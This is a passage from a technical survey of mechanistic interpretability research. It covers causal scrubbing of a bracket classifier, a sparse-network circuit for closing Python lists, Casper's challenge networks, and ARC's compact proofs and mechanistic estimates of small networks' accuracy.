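When the researchers added the first-bracket check to the explanation, scrubbing could no longer replace "(())" with "))((". The recovered loss rose to 93%, and the loss on balanced strings fell by half, to 0.65.

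The researchers point out that the 88% score alone would not have revealed that the explanation was incomplete. The claimed feature and the true one are highly correlated. Every balanced string has equal counts and starts with an opening bracket, so many of the swaps that the incomplete explanation allowed did no harm. The team had a second score to compare with the first only because its earlier study of the heads' outputs had led it to suspect the extra check.

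### Filling in the details

The next version of the explanation specified that the count heads get their information from the averaging head's output at the first bracket and from the identity of that bracket. This recovered 88%. The researchers then split the averaging head's output into the predicted part, (2p − 1)**v**, and a remainder, which they replaced with remainders from unrelated strings. The score barely changed, which is good evidence that the count heads depend on the proportion and not on something else in the averaging head's output.

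The evidence that they depend on the averaging head at all is weaker than one might expect. Replacing the head's output with its output on a random string, chosen without restriction, still recovered 84%. The four-point drop is statistically clear, but it is small given that the replacement removes the quantity on which the whole test depends.

The horizon head was harder to explain. To test whether it uses only the result of the depth test at each position, scrubbing took its input at every position from a different string, using up to 40 strings. The head responds to a failure at any position, so a single false alarm can make the network reject a balanced string. If each position had a 2% chance of a false alarm, there would be at least one across 40 positions 55% of the time. Scrubbing this way recovered 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced strings.

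Part of the problem was that the averaging head also attends somewhat to earlier positions. The researchers replaced p(i) with an adjusted proportion that accounts for this, and the score rose to 84%.

The algorithm still works despite the leakage. Suppose half of all the brackets in a string are opening ones. If more than half of the later brackets are opening, fewer than half of the earlier ones must be. Weighting every bracket equally would give a proportion of exactly ½, but the head gives each later bracket more weight than each earlier one, so the adjusted proportion is above ½ exactly when p(i) is. If the numbers of opening and closing brackets differ, the two proportions can disagree, but the string has already failed the test for equal counts.

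The table gives the main results. The percentage for the constant guess comes from putting its loss into the same formula, not from a scrubbing experiment.

| Explanation tested | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Equal-count and horizon tests | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, plus the first-bracket check | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the count heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
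| First-bracket version, plus how the horizon head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these details together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

A more detailed explanation usually allows more replacements, each of which can fail, so some drop in the score is normal. The loss for the full account is almost exactly the sum of the losses for its two halves, which suggests that their errors are largely separate. The researchers also had signs of a route they had left out, in which another second-layer head detects some depth failures and passes that information to a count head.

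Before adjusting for leakage, the researchers had tried specifying which components supply the horizon head's input at each position. This more detailed claim should not have scored higher, but it raised the score from 77% to 84%. Scrubbing now took different parts of each input from different strings, which removed some of the false alarms. The researchers did not trust the improvement, because the detailed claim also implies that taking all the parts from one string should be harmless, and doing that had already given the lower score. They suggest letting an adversary choose which replacements to make together. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* describes a related problem, in which a false explanation passes because its errors cancel out across inputs.

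### What does 72% mean?

In a comment on the results, one of the researchers noted that the final loss of 1.22 is worse than that of a constant guess. About 26% of the random strings were balanced. A model that ignored its input and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of

−0.26 log 0.26 − 0.74 log 0.74 = 0.573

That guess scores 87% on Redwood's scale, so an explanation that scores 87% is no better than a model that does nothing. The two versions at 88% are barely above this level, and only the one at 93% is clearly above it.

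In the same comment, the researcher argued that the explanation was still meaningful because the original network is extremely confident. Shuffling the answers makes it wrong on 39% of strings and gives a loss of 4.30. That is about 11 per mistake, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of 1 in 70,000. The scrubbed network keeps this confidence, so a modest number of mistakes produces a very large loss. The researcher expected that simply rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below that of the constant guess. The network's accuracy also supports the explanation, since it was right on 82% of strings after scrubbing, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right on 74%.

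Tao Lin, who wrote the project's software, replied that nobody else should be expected to care about scores worse than a constant guess "without very extensive justification". That seems right for the 72% on its own. The comparison between 88% and 93% is more reliable because both experiments used the same network, strings and scale.

A researcher who helped develop the method later had broader doubts, and said it had been a substantial mistake to think they knew what "loss explained" means. The researcher would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. With a lower score, they could say only that it was partly correct, and did not know whether it was good enough to be useful or so incomplete as to be nearly worthless. They proposed using the score to search for explanations, but judging those explanations by what they make possible, such as constructing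 inputs on which the network fails.

### A circuit for closing nested lists

A later study of brackets in computer code did use an explanation in this way. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes its role easier to trace. For the same loss on code, the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary (*dense*) networks. However, sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability.

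In one of the tasks, the network has to finish a Python list. A flat list such as `[a, b, c` needs one closing bracket, and a nested one such as `[ [a, b], [c, d` needs two. Gao and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could do this, then simplified it by hand. The result has three steps:

1. The embedding of an opening square bracket produces an "open bracket" signal, which is absent at other tokens.
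2. An attention head gives nearly equal weight to every token so far, so it computes the average of this signal. It writes the average to a single channel of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues interpret as the depth of the list.
3. A second head turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. Its attention scores grow with the average and compete with an *attention sink*, a fixed score that belongs to no token and absorbs attention when the other scores are low. If there were only one token to attend to, a score 5 below the sink's would give it less than 1% of the attention, and a score 5 above would give it more than 99%. The head is therefore almost silent for flat lists and active for nested ones, where it raises the score for two closing brackets.

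Gao and colleagues are "reasonably confident" that the network works this way on their task, but the description leaves some things out. They removed a final MLP and another attention layer that did much the same thing as the first head, then rescaled two signals to compensate. The circuit's six channels also have 283 connections to the rest of the network, most of which the description omits.

### Two failures predicted from the circuit

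An average depends on how many tokens there are. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head switches on at 0.15. (The real signal has a different scale, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One bracket | Yes |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two brackets | Yes |
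| Long nested list | 2 | 100 | 0.02 | One bracket | No |
| Flat list after a comment containing "[" | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | Two brackets | No |

Gao and colleagues used the circuit to predict the failures in the last two rows, and both occurred. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list made the network close the list twice. The complete network wrongly closed long nested lists with a single bracket, and this error varied with the strength of the depth channel.

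The circuit is clearly a shortcut. It works when lists are of typical length and the surrounding code contains no stray brackets, but Python code doesn't have to meet either condition. As described, the circuit also doesn't subtract for closing brackets, so it measures how densely opening brackets occur rather than how deeply the list is nested.

Redwood's classifier also relies on an attention head that takes averages, but its average covers only brackets, and closing brackets lower it as much as opening ones raise it. Equal numbers of opening and closing brackets give an average of exactly ½ whether the string has 4 brackets or 40, so the same threshold works for every length. No single threshold works for the list circuit, because the average for a given depth shrinks as the context grows. Attention maps would not reveal this difference if they showed evenly spread weights in both networks.

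Even the better average becomes harder to use on long strings. The proportion of opening brackets is 0.525 when there are 21 out of 40, but 0.5025 when there are 201 out of 400. The network would need to detect ever smaller differences from ½, which is one reason to expect a trained version of the counting algorithm to fail at some length.

Dense networks of similar ability, which Gao and colleagues had not analysed, also failed on long lists. The failure is therefore not peculiar to sparse training, and it suggests that the dense networks may also use some kind of average. They may still use a different circuit, since a network could lose track of an early bracket in a long context for other reasons. Testing whether the dense networks' errors depend on the ratio of brackets to tokens, and not just on length, would help to distinguish these explanations.

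These predictions are more convincing than a high score on the original task would have been. They cover inputs unlike those used to find the circuit, and they specify which wrong answer the network will give. The predicted errors also go in opposite directions, with too many closing brackets in one case and too few in the other.

### The caveat about averages

To isolate a circuit, Gao and colleagues froze everything outside it at its average value over the training data. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test because it resamples irrelevant values, and in early results it was much harder for the sparse circuits to pass. It also requires values with the same supposed meaning to be interchangeable, which was true of the circuits only for some tasks. For example, the depth channel's exact strength carries information, with different levels outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested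 list.

Gao and colleagues accept that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard, and that full confidence will require some form of causal scrubbing. They defend using averages by arguing that putting a network in an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. When they instead removed the circuit and kept everything else, performance was severely damaged.

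They also argue that patching between paired inputs can miss part of a circuit. In another of their tasks, the network has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string. Both programs in each pair use the same variable name, so patching from one to the other never changes the name, and a circuit can pass the test even if it lacks the part that copies the name. Freezing that part at its average output removes the name and shows that the circuit is incomplete without it.

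For the list circuit, the successful predictions partly offset this weakness. They support the averaging step and the threshold, but they provide little evidence about the components removed when the circuit was simplified by hand.

### Simplified models that fail on new strings

Researchers often simplify a network before they interpret it, as Gao and colleagues did by hand. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a simplified network still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

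Their bracket task had 20 types of bracket, and the network had to predict the next symbol. This takes more than counting, because the network has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. After `([]{`, for example, the next closing bracket must be `}`. The training data was 200,000 strings nested at most 10 deep.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer and scored them on closing brackets at least 10 positions away from their partners. The networks were perfect on new strings whose pattern of opening and closing had appeared in training with other bracket types, almost perfect on strings with new patterns, and about 75% accurate on strings with deeper nesting.

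The method resembled an algorithm that people had already written for transformers. The first layer spreads its attention widely to work out the depth at each position, and the second uses the depth to find the unmatched bracket. (A later section covers a theorem on how much the attention patterns of such networks can vary.)

The researchers then simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. They reduced the queries and keys to the few directions that account for most of their variation, replaced each query and key with the centre of its nearest cluster, or gave all the attention to the token with the highest score. They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training strings.

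With four directions left, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original on nearly 100% of strings with familiar patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often gave different answers. A researcher who studied only the simplified version, and checked it only on familiar patterns, would have wrongly predicted that the original network could not generalise.

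This is probably because the strongest directions capture coarse features, such as the depth's parity (whether it is odd or even). When a version with eight directions went wrong, it often attended to a bracket two levels too high or too low, where the depth has the same parity. The original made similar mistakes on shallow brackets. But at depths 11 and 12 the original often succeeded where the simplified version failed, so it must have been using finer distinctions that the eight directions left out. Directions that account for little of the variation in the training data can therefore still be essential on harder strings.

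Giving all the attention to one token produced the opposite error. This version closely matched the original on familiar and new patterns but was slightly more accurate on deeper strings. On those strings, the original often gave its highest score to the correct bracket but still answered wrongly because too much attention went to other tokens. The simplification removed this cause of error. The explanation that "the head attends to the most recent unmatched bracket" makes the same simplification, so it would predict success where the network fails.

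Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer transformers trained on Java functions and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, counting only cases the original model got right. The largest gap was for words that had already appeared in the function. Simplifying one head, which behaved like an induction head, reduced agreement to 75% on Java and to as low as 61% on the other languages. Predictions that depend on nearby text, such as spaces and keywords, showed smaller gaps. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, perhaps because other features of real code help predict which bracket comes next.

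Calculating the directions from a wider range of strings might close some of these gaps, but it requires knowing in advance which kinds of string matter. There are too many bracket strings to check them all, unlike the pairs of numbers in modular addition, so a simplified model that matches the original on every string tested may still differ from it on longer or more deeply nested ones.

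## A hidden labelling rule that the network never learned

In the cases so far, the researchers knew the network's training task and often had a likely procedure in mind. In February 2023, Stephen Casper of MIT published two trained networks without saying how their training data had been labelled, and challenged others to recover each network's labelling rule and mechanism. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper explains that interpretability researchers too often pick problems that suit their methods.

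Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both challenges. One network classified images of handwritten digits by their distance from a particular image, with label 1 for small or large distances and 0 for medium ones. It had learned detectors for closeness to that image and for its opposite, so its mechanism revealed the rule. The other network, a transformer, labelled pairs of numbers, and its mechanism did not reveal the rule.

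### The rule

The transformer has one layer, with eight attention heads and an MLP of 1,024 units. It takes two numbers from 0 to 112, x and y, followed by a third token that is always the same. It outputs its answer, 0 or 1, at the third token. Casper trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, using much of the code from Nanda and colleagues' work on modular addition. The trained model labelled about 97% of the other half correctly.

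Casper later published the rule, which keeps a running total that starts at zero:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, take the remainder after division by 8, subtract 5, and add the result.
4. If y < 133 − x and the total is below −3, add 5.5.
5. The label is 0 if the total is negative and 1 otherwise.

For x = 40 and y = 64, x² and 200√y are both 1,600, so step 1 narrowly fails to apply. Step 2 doesn't apply either, and step 3 subtracts 1, so the label is 0. With x unchanged and y = 65, step 1 adds 3 and the label becomes 1.

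The amount added in step 3 depends only on x and can change sharply between neighbouring values. For example, it is 1 when x is 41 and −5 when x is 42. The labels therefore form irregular stripes on a grid with one row for each value of x. Some rows contain only 0s or only 1s. In the others, the label changes once or twice, at points set by the three inequalities.

### Two filters and an AND

Heimersheim, writing as StefanHex, described the solution to the transformer challenge in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (2023). The solvers first replaced each head's attention pattern with its average over all inputs. This simpler network still labelled 92.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.6% for the full network, so they analysed it instead.

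With attention fixed, the residual stream at the third token, just after the attention layer, is a constant plus one vector for x and one for y. Two directions in the stream carry most of the decision. The position along each is a sum of two learned numbers, apart from a constant:

α = a(x) + a′(y)
β = b(x) + b′(y)

The solvers call these "filters". The network outputs 1 if both α and β are above their thresholds, and the MLP computes this logical AND.

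Suppose the filters have these values:

- for x = 40, a = 2 and b = 1
- for x = 111, a = −4 and b = 3
- for y = 10, a′ = 1 and b′ = −2
- for y = 90, a′ = 0 and b′ = 3

If the thresholds are 1 for α and 0 for β, the answers are as follows.

| x, y | α | β | α above 1? | β above 0? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 10 | 3 | −1 | Yes | No | 0 |
| 40, 90 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 111, 10 | −3 | 1 | No | Yes | 0 |
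| 111, 90 | −4 | 6 | No | Yes | 0 |

The filter values are invented, but all four answers match Casper's rule. The calculation uses no square roots or remainders. Every label in row 111 is 0, and the network can produce these labels with a single low number for x = 111.

The real filters are four lists of 114 numbers. Together with the thresholds, they reproduce 97.9% of the fixed-attention network's answers, but only 91.5% of the full network's. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn concluded that the network had mostly memorised the shapes of the labelled regions in a compressed form.

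### How well the tests support the solution

The solvers tested the decision stage with causal scrubbing, replacing values in the residual stream after attention with values from other inputs.

| Values replaced | Full network | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| All but three directions | 99.3% | 92.6% |
| All but two directions | 97.1% | 91.2% |
| The same, and each filter's value swapped for another on the same side of its threshold | 94.1% | 89.1% |
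| The same, and either filter's value swapped freely when the other is below its threshold | 94.1% | 88.8% |

The write-up is inconsistent about whether these percentages measure agreement with the correct labels or with the network's original answers. For the full network, the second is more likely, because 99.3% is higher than the network's accuracy.

On either reading, two directions and an AND account for most of the decision. Swapping values within the same side of a threshold lost three points, which suggests that the filters are not purely yes-or-no signals. The scrubbing started after attention, so it didn't test how the network computes the filter values from the tokens.

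In another test, the solvers added random vectors to the residual stream and checked whether the thresholds still predicted the answer. They did when the vectors were small, but the predictions quickly failed as the vectors got larger. The solvers note that large vectors put the network in states it never normally reaches, and that the MLP only approximates an AND. This defence is reasonable, but it means the explanation only covers the network's usual activations.

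The treatment of attention is the weakest part of the solution. Holding attention constant raises the error rate from 1.4% to 7.3%. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn suspected that the variation in attention was essentially noise, and that the rest of the network had learned to compensate for it. They correctly predicted that the fixed-attention network's mistakes would lie close to a threshold. But almost any moderate disturbance, including the loss of useful information, would affect those pairs first, and they did not consider the result conclusive. They also expected that a network trained with fixed attention would do almost as well. Training one would be a more direct test.

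### A rival account of the same network

Rick Goldstein, an independent researcher, found evidence against the noise explanation. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* (2023) reports how often the network kept its original answer when only some heads were fixed at their average.

| Heads left free | Answers unchanged |
|---|---|
| None | 92.9% |
| Head 2 | 97.1% |
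| Head 4 | 95.4% |
| Any other single head | 92.9–93.3% |
| Heads 2 and 4 | 98.9% |

Two heads therefore account for most of the effect of varying attention. If the variation were noise, there would be no obvious reason for it to matter much more in these two heads than in the other six. Goldstein suggests that the two heads carry information about y to the third token. Head 2 attends to y more than the other heads do, though this is weaker evidence than the ablations.

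In Goldstein's account, x determines a row's pattern and the cutoffs where its label changes, and MLP units compare y with those cutoffs. In row 40, for example, one unit could activate when y is above 64.5 and favour the answer 1, while another could activate when y is below 64.5 and favour 0. When everything else feeding the output was removed, four selected MLP units reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers.

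Goldstein (2023), in *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, had already set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that it followed Casper's rule on every pair. The hand-set network stores the cutoffs for each x and compares y with them. This proves that a one-layer transformer can work this way, but not that the trained one does. A linear probe on the residual stream after attention predicted 85.2% of the trained network's answers but only 75.5% of the hand-set network's. Changing how the hand-set network combined x and y raised the second figure to 84.0%. Goldstein was slightly less confident in this account of the trained network after the experiments.

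Goldstein argues in a later post that if this account is right and the earlier one is wrong, causal scrubbing failed to detect the error. But the two accounts are partly compatible. A few MLP units can implement an AND between two filters, and in both accounts the network stores numbers for each x instead of calculating x^1.5. They disagree mainly about attention, which the scrubbing did not test.

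### Was solving the network enough?

Casper accepted the challenge as solved, but "with an asterisk", because Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had explained the mechanism without finding the code for the rule. They did not see this as a failure, since they had set out to explain what the network does and didn't expect the original rule to improve their predictions of its behaviour.

Taken literally, that expectation is wrong. The rule agrees with the full network on 98.6% of pairs, while the solvers' two filters agree on 91.5%, so the rule is better for predicting the network's answer to a new pair. But the rule cannot predict any of the network's roughly 180 mistakes, or what happens when a researcher changes an internal value. The solvers' claim is much more convincing in both cases, and evidence that their account predicts the full network's individual mistakes would strengthen it.

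They had a stronger case when they argued that nobody could read the original code from the weights. Even a perfect network would not reveal all of it. The total is always a whole number before step 4, so adding 5 instead of 5.5 would give exactly the same labels. At best, a researcher could recover an equivalent rule, and that is harder with this network because it gets some labels wrong near the curves that the inequalities describe.

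### Interpolation as a third possibility

Casper thinks the network labels points by interpolating from nearby ones instead of running an "interesting, coherent internal algorithm". *Interpolation* here means predicting the answer to a new input from its similarity to training examples. It neither carries out the steps of a genuine algorithm nor applies one simpler rule to every input, as a typical shortcut does. The accuracy of interpolation depends on how well the training examples cover the inputs and how often the answer changes between them.

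The training data made interpolation easy. Half of all pairs were in the training set, so each row had about 56 labelled examples, and about three-quarters of the held-out pairs had a training example beside them in the same row.

This may also explain why the network learned the irregular stripes so well but made mistakes near curved boundaries, a question Casper left open. The network receives the numbers as arbitrary tokens, so it has no value of x to raise to the power 1.5. It can learn a few numbers for each row, and the training examples in that row are enough for it to learn the general pattern but not to place the cutoffs exactly. With half the pairs left out of training, a change of label has on average two untrained pairs next to it, and the row's own examples don't show which side of the cutoff those pairs fall on.

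Goldstein found that the network made no mistakes on rows with a single label, some on rows with one change of label, and generally more on rows with two, as this explanation predicts. But imprecise stored cutoffs would produce a similar pattern. When Goldstein added noise to the hand-set transformer's values for y, errors appeared near the boundaries, though not always in the same areas as the trained network's.

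As with base conversion, a stronger test of interpolation would be to withhold a whole block of inputs, in this case one that a curve passes through.

### Interpolation and algorithms can overlap

Replying to a comment on the later post, Goldstein suggested that the network might have a coherent algorithm for the row patterns and use interpolation only to locate the cutoffs. The network also had to learn from the labels which values behave alike and so count as "nearby", because the arbitrary tokens don't make 64 more similar to 65 than to 3.

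Models that predict from similarity to training examples can do well on new inputs if they learn the similarity measure. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained kernel machines, which predict from weighted similarities to the training examples, on modular arithmetic. After each round of fitting, their method measured which input directions most affected the predictions, adjusted the similarity measure to emphasise them, and fitted the data again. The machines fitted the training pairs exactly in every round, but their accuracy on new pairs stayed near zero for several rounds and then rose sharply to 100%.

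The final similarity measure had a regular striped structure, and neural networks trained on the same tasks developed a similar structure. Mallinar and colleagues proved that, given suitable features of this kind and all the data, a kernel machine computes the same function as the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition. Showing that a network predicts from similarity therefore doesn't rule out that it uses an algorithm. To support Casper's claim, one would need to specify the similarity measure and show that it fails where the rule would succeed.

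*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* uses a task on which a fixed similarity measure must fail. Each cell in a row of bits becomes 1 if it and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. The training data omits the correct output for one of the eight possible three-bit patterns. If that pattern is 110, the correct output is 0, but the three patterns that differ from it by one bit (010, 100 and 111) all give 1, so a prediction based on the nearest examples is wrong.

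Two-layer transformers recovered the missing value for the hidden pattern in 47 of 60 longer training runs. They had to predict several steps ahead, so a wrong value caused errors in later cells whose correct values were in the training data. This shows that transformers are not limited to interpolation. Casper's network had no such indirect evidence to learn from, and little need for it.

### How far the result generalises

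Casper concludes more broadly that researchers should not assume that networks find programs "deep down", and should expect limited progress in explaining larger networks on tasks nobody has hand-picked. *Deep learning as program synthesis* (2026) defends nearly the opposite hypothesis, that deep learning works by searching for simple, compositional algorithms. Modular addition is one of its main examples, though it acknowledges that such cases don't show that deep learning always works this way.

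A count across many tasks is more useful than either example. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small trained transformers into a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's, then removed every part they could. They counted a translation as successful if the shortened program matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs.

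| Type of task | Networks that worked on longer inputs | Networks that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting or copying | Succeeded on all 8 tasks | Failed on all 3 |
| Recognising formal languages | Succeeded on 9 of 14 | Failed on all 3 |

Simple programs were therefore common among networks that generalised to longer inputs, and the method found none in those that didn't. A failed translation is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the method can miss a program if the network doesn't meet the method's technical assumptions. The tasks also came from research on which problems have short programs for transformers, so we can infer little from them about how often networks learn programs on an arbitrary task.

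Casper deliberately chose an awkward rule. There is no obvious compact way to compute it, comparable to the trigonometric method for modular addition, and a network can probably learn step 3 more easily as a table with one entry for each x than as the formula. The challenge is good evidence that a network can score 98.6% without learning the rule behind its labels, but it doesn't show how common this is, because it covers a single network trained on one unusual rule.

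## Finding the second-largest number: explaining accuracy from the weights

The two-filter account of Casper's network disagreed with the full network on 8.5% of inputs, and it is hard to say whether that makes it a good explanation or a poor one. A stricter standard is whether a researcher can use an explanation to calculate the network's accuracy from its weights. Accuracy is easy to measure directly in a small network, but calculating it tests the explanation, because anything important that the explanation leaves out should make the answer wrong or vague.

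### Proving a lower bound

A compact proof is a guaranteed lower bound on a network's accuracy that takes less work than checking every input. Before Wu and colleagues applied the method to group multiplication, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried it on a simpler task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

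The attention head in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number smaller by 1, so a single 40 gets 53% of the attention even against three 39s. The head then copies what it attends to.

A proof starts with a theorem that, for any weights, a certain program never returns a number higher than the network's true accuracy. Running the program on a particular network's weights then gives a lower bound on that network's accuracy, and the amount of computation in the run is the measure of the proof's length.

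The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million lists. A much shorter one uses the fact that an attention head takes a weighted average. For example, the network must be right on the list 7, 40, 12, 25 if it is right on every list that ends in 25, has 40 as its largest number and uses at most one other number, either 7 or 12. The shorter proof therefore only has to check lists with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst possible order for those numbers, so it counts some lists as failures even though the network gets them right.

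Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends on a number's size. They treat all sufficiently small numbers alike and assume the most harmful one is present.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
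| The same, without combining related terms first | 2 million | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how understanding can improve a bound without making the proof longer. Suppose the right answer's lead over a wrong one is the sum of two terms, y + 1 and −y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10, so the lead is always 1. A program that takes the worst value of each term separately gets 1 − 10 = −9 and can't guarantee that the right answer wins. A researcher who knows that the second term depends almost entirely on y can have the program combine the terms first, which gives the true lead of 1.

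More accurate explanations also gave better bounds. Some of the programs approximate the attention scores with a single pattern, in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. These programs tended to give higher bounds for networks that fitted the pattern more closely.

### From guarantees to estimates

Gross and colleagues describe their method as *pessimal ablation*. A proof has to allow for the worst values that the unexplained parts of a network could take, instead of setting those parts to zero or an average.

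This makes proofs very sensitive to small errors. Ten unrelated errors of size 1, each equally likely to be positive or negative, typically add up to about 3, but a proof must allow for 10. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the attention matrices separately, the error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the bound became useless. So a loose bound does not necessarily mean that the explanation is poor.

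ARC, which funded this work, concluded that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes the alternative, which is to assume that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a relationship. People reason this way when they estimate that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, which nobody has proved. An estimate of this kind for the largest-of-four networks came much closer to their true accuracy than the proofs did.

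ARC now calls such a figure a mechanistic estimate. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its main requirement is that the estimate not assume untested inputs behave like tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a function whose structure suggests an average output of 0, but which returns 1 on all 100 tested inputs. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator can count only those 100 ones and must keep its estimate for all other inputs at 0 until someone finds a structural reason to change it.

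The practical goal is to estimate how likely rare failures are. Suppose a failure requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating how often all three occur together by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs. If researchers can see from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples in total, then multiply them.

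### Two yardsticks

The first measure compares an estimate's error with that of random sampling using the same amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is p, testing it on n random inputs gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/n. For an accuracy of 95.3% and 1,000 inputs, the typical error is about 0.7 percentage points. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always match or beat sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure. Since a single estimate could be close by luck, the comparison should average over many networks, such as copies with noise added to their weights.

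The second yardstick, surprise accounting, measures an explanation in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin toss. The total has two parts:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE in all 256 possible cases. With no explanation, these outputs carry 256 bits of surprise. Noticing that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so the remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75) bits, which brings the total to about 107 bits. One half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the other, so one of the two is always TRUE. Checking this takes 23 bits and leaves no remaining surprise.

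ARC regards a network as fully understood when the total is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. By this standard, even a table of stored answers is a good enough explanation if no other explanation has a lower total.

### Ten parameters

AlgZoo, which ARC released in January 2026, includes networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which update a set of hidden units after reading each number:

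new h = ReLU(W h + u x)

Here h holds the values of the hidden units, x is the number just read, W and u contain weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. After the last number, another set of weights turns h into a score for each position. The inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The smallest of these networks has two hidden units and reads two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a hand-built version that is always right. If its units are p and q, each step computes

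new p = ReLU(x − p + q)
new q = ReLU(−x + p − q)

and the final scores are p − q for the first position and q − p for the second. On the list 3, 5, the units are (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The scores are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks the first position. For any two numbers, p − q ends up equal to the second number minus the first.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but less regular sizes. The second position's score minus the first's is a x₁ − b x₂, where a and b are positive and depend on which hidden units are active. In four of the six cases, only one unit is active at the end, and the signs and rough sizes of the weights guarantee the right answer. In the other two, which include all pairs of nearly equal numbers, both units are active, and the network is reliable only if a and b are almost equal. They agree to within about 1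 part in 2,048.

The error rate follows from this mismatch. On a graph of x₁ against x₂, the network should change its answer along the line x₁ = x₂, but it does so along a x₁ = b x₂. The angle between these lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong only in the two thin wedges between them, on opposite sides of the origin. Random pairs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate is

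2 × (1/4,096) / 2π ≈ 1/13,000

which is very close to the measured rate. The calculation takes a handful of operations, while sampling would take tens of thousands of inputs to reach similar precision.

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in each of the four one-unit cases | 4 |
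| That a and b agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in each of the two two-unit cases | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The third check seems redundant, because when only one unit is active, the ratio of a to b is the size of one of the weights in W. Dropping this check would reduce the total to 36 bits. ARC considers 40 bits a plausible match for the amount of optimisation, since training probably had to make a and b almost equal. ARC therefore says it fully understands this network.

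### Thirty-two parameters

The next network has four hidden units, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Checking every case separately would no longer be an adequate explanation, because the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of steps. ARC instead used approximate symmetries in the weights to treat similar cases together.

This produced two estimates, which used different symmetries and different amounts of computation. Both were roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network too, though it is less sure. The analysis again led to a better hand-built version, which is 99.99% accurate.

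### A running maximum in the largest network

The third network has 16 hidden units and 432 parameters. It takes ten numbers as input and finds the second-largest correctly 95.3% of the time. Even with symmetries, there are too many cases to check, so ARC looked for hidden units that compute something recognisable.

Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the others. After rescaling, they approximately follow

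new u₂ = ReLU(u₂ + u₄)
new u₄ = ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄)

Let m be the sum u₂ + u₄ before a step, and suppose that it equals the largest number so far, or 0 if none has been positive. Since m is never negative, the new u₂ is simply m. The new u₄ follows from the identity

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

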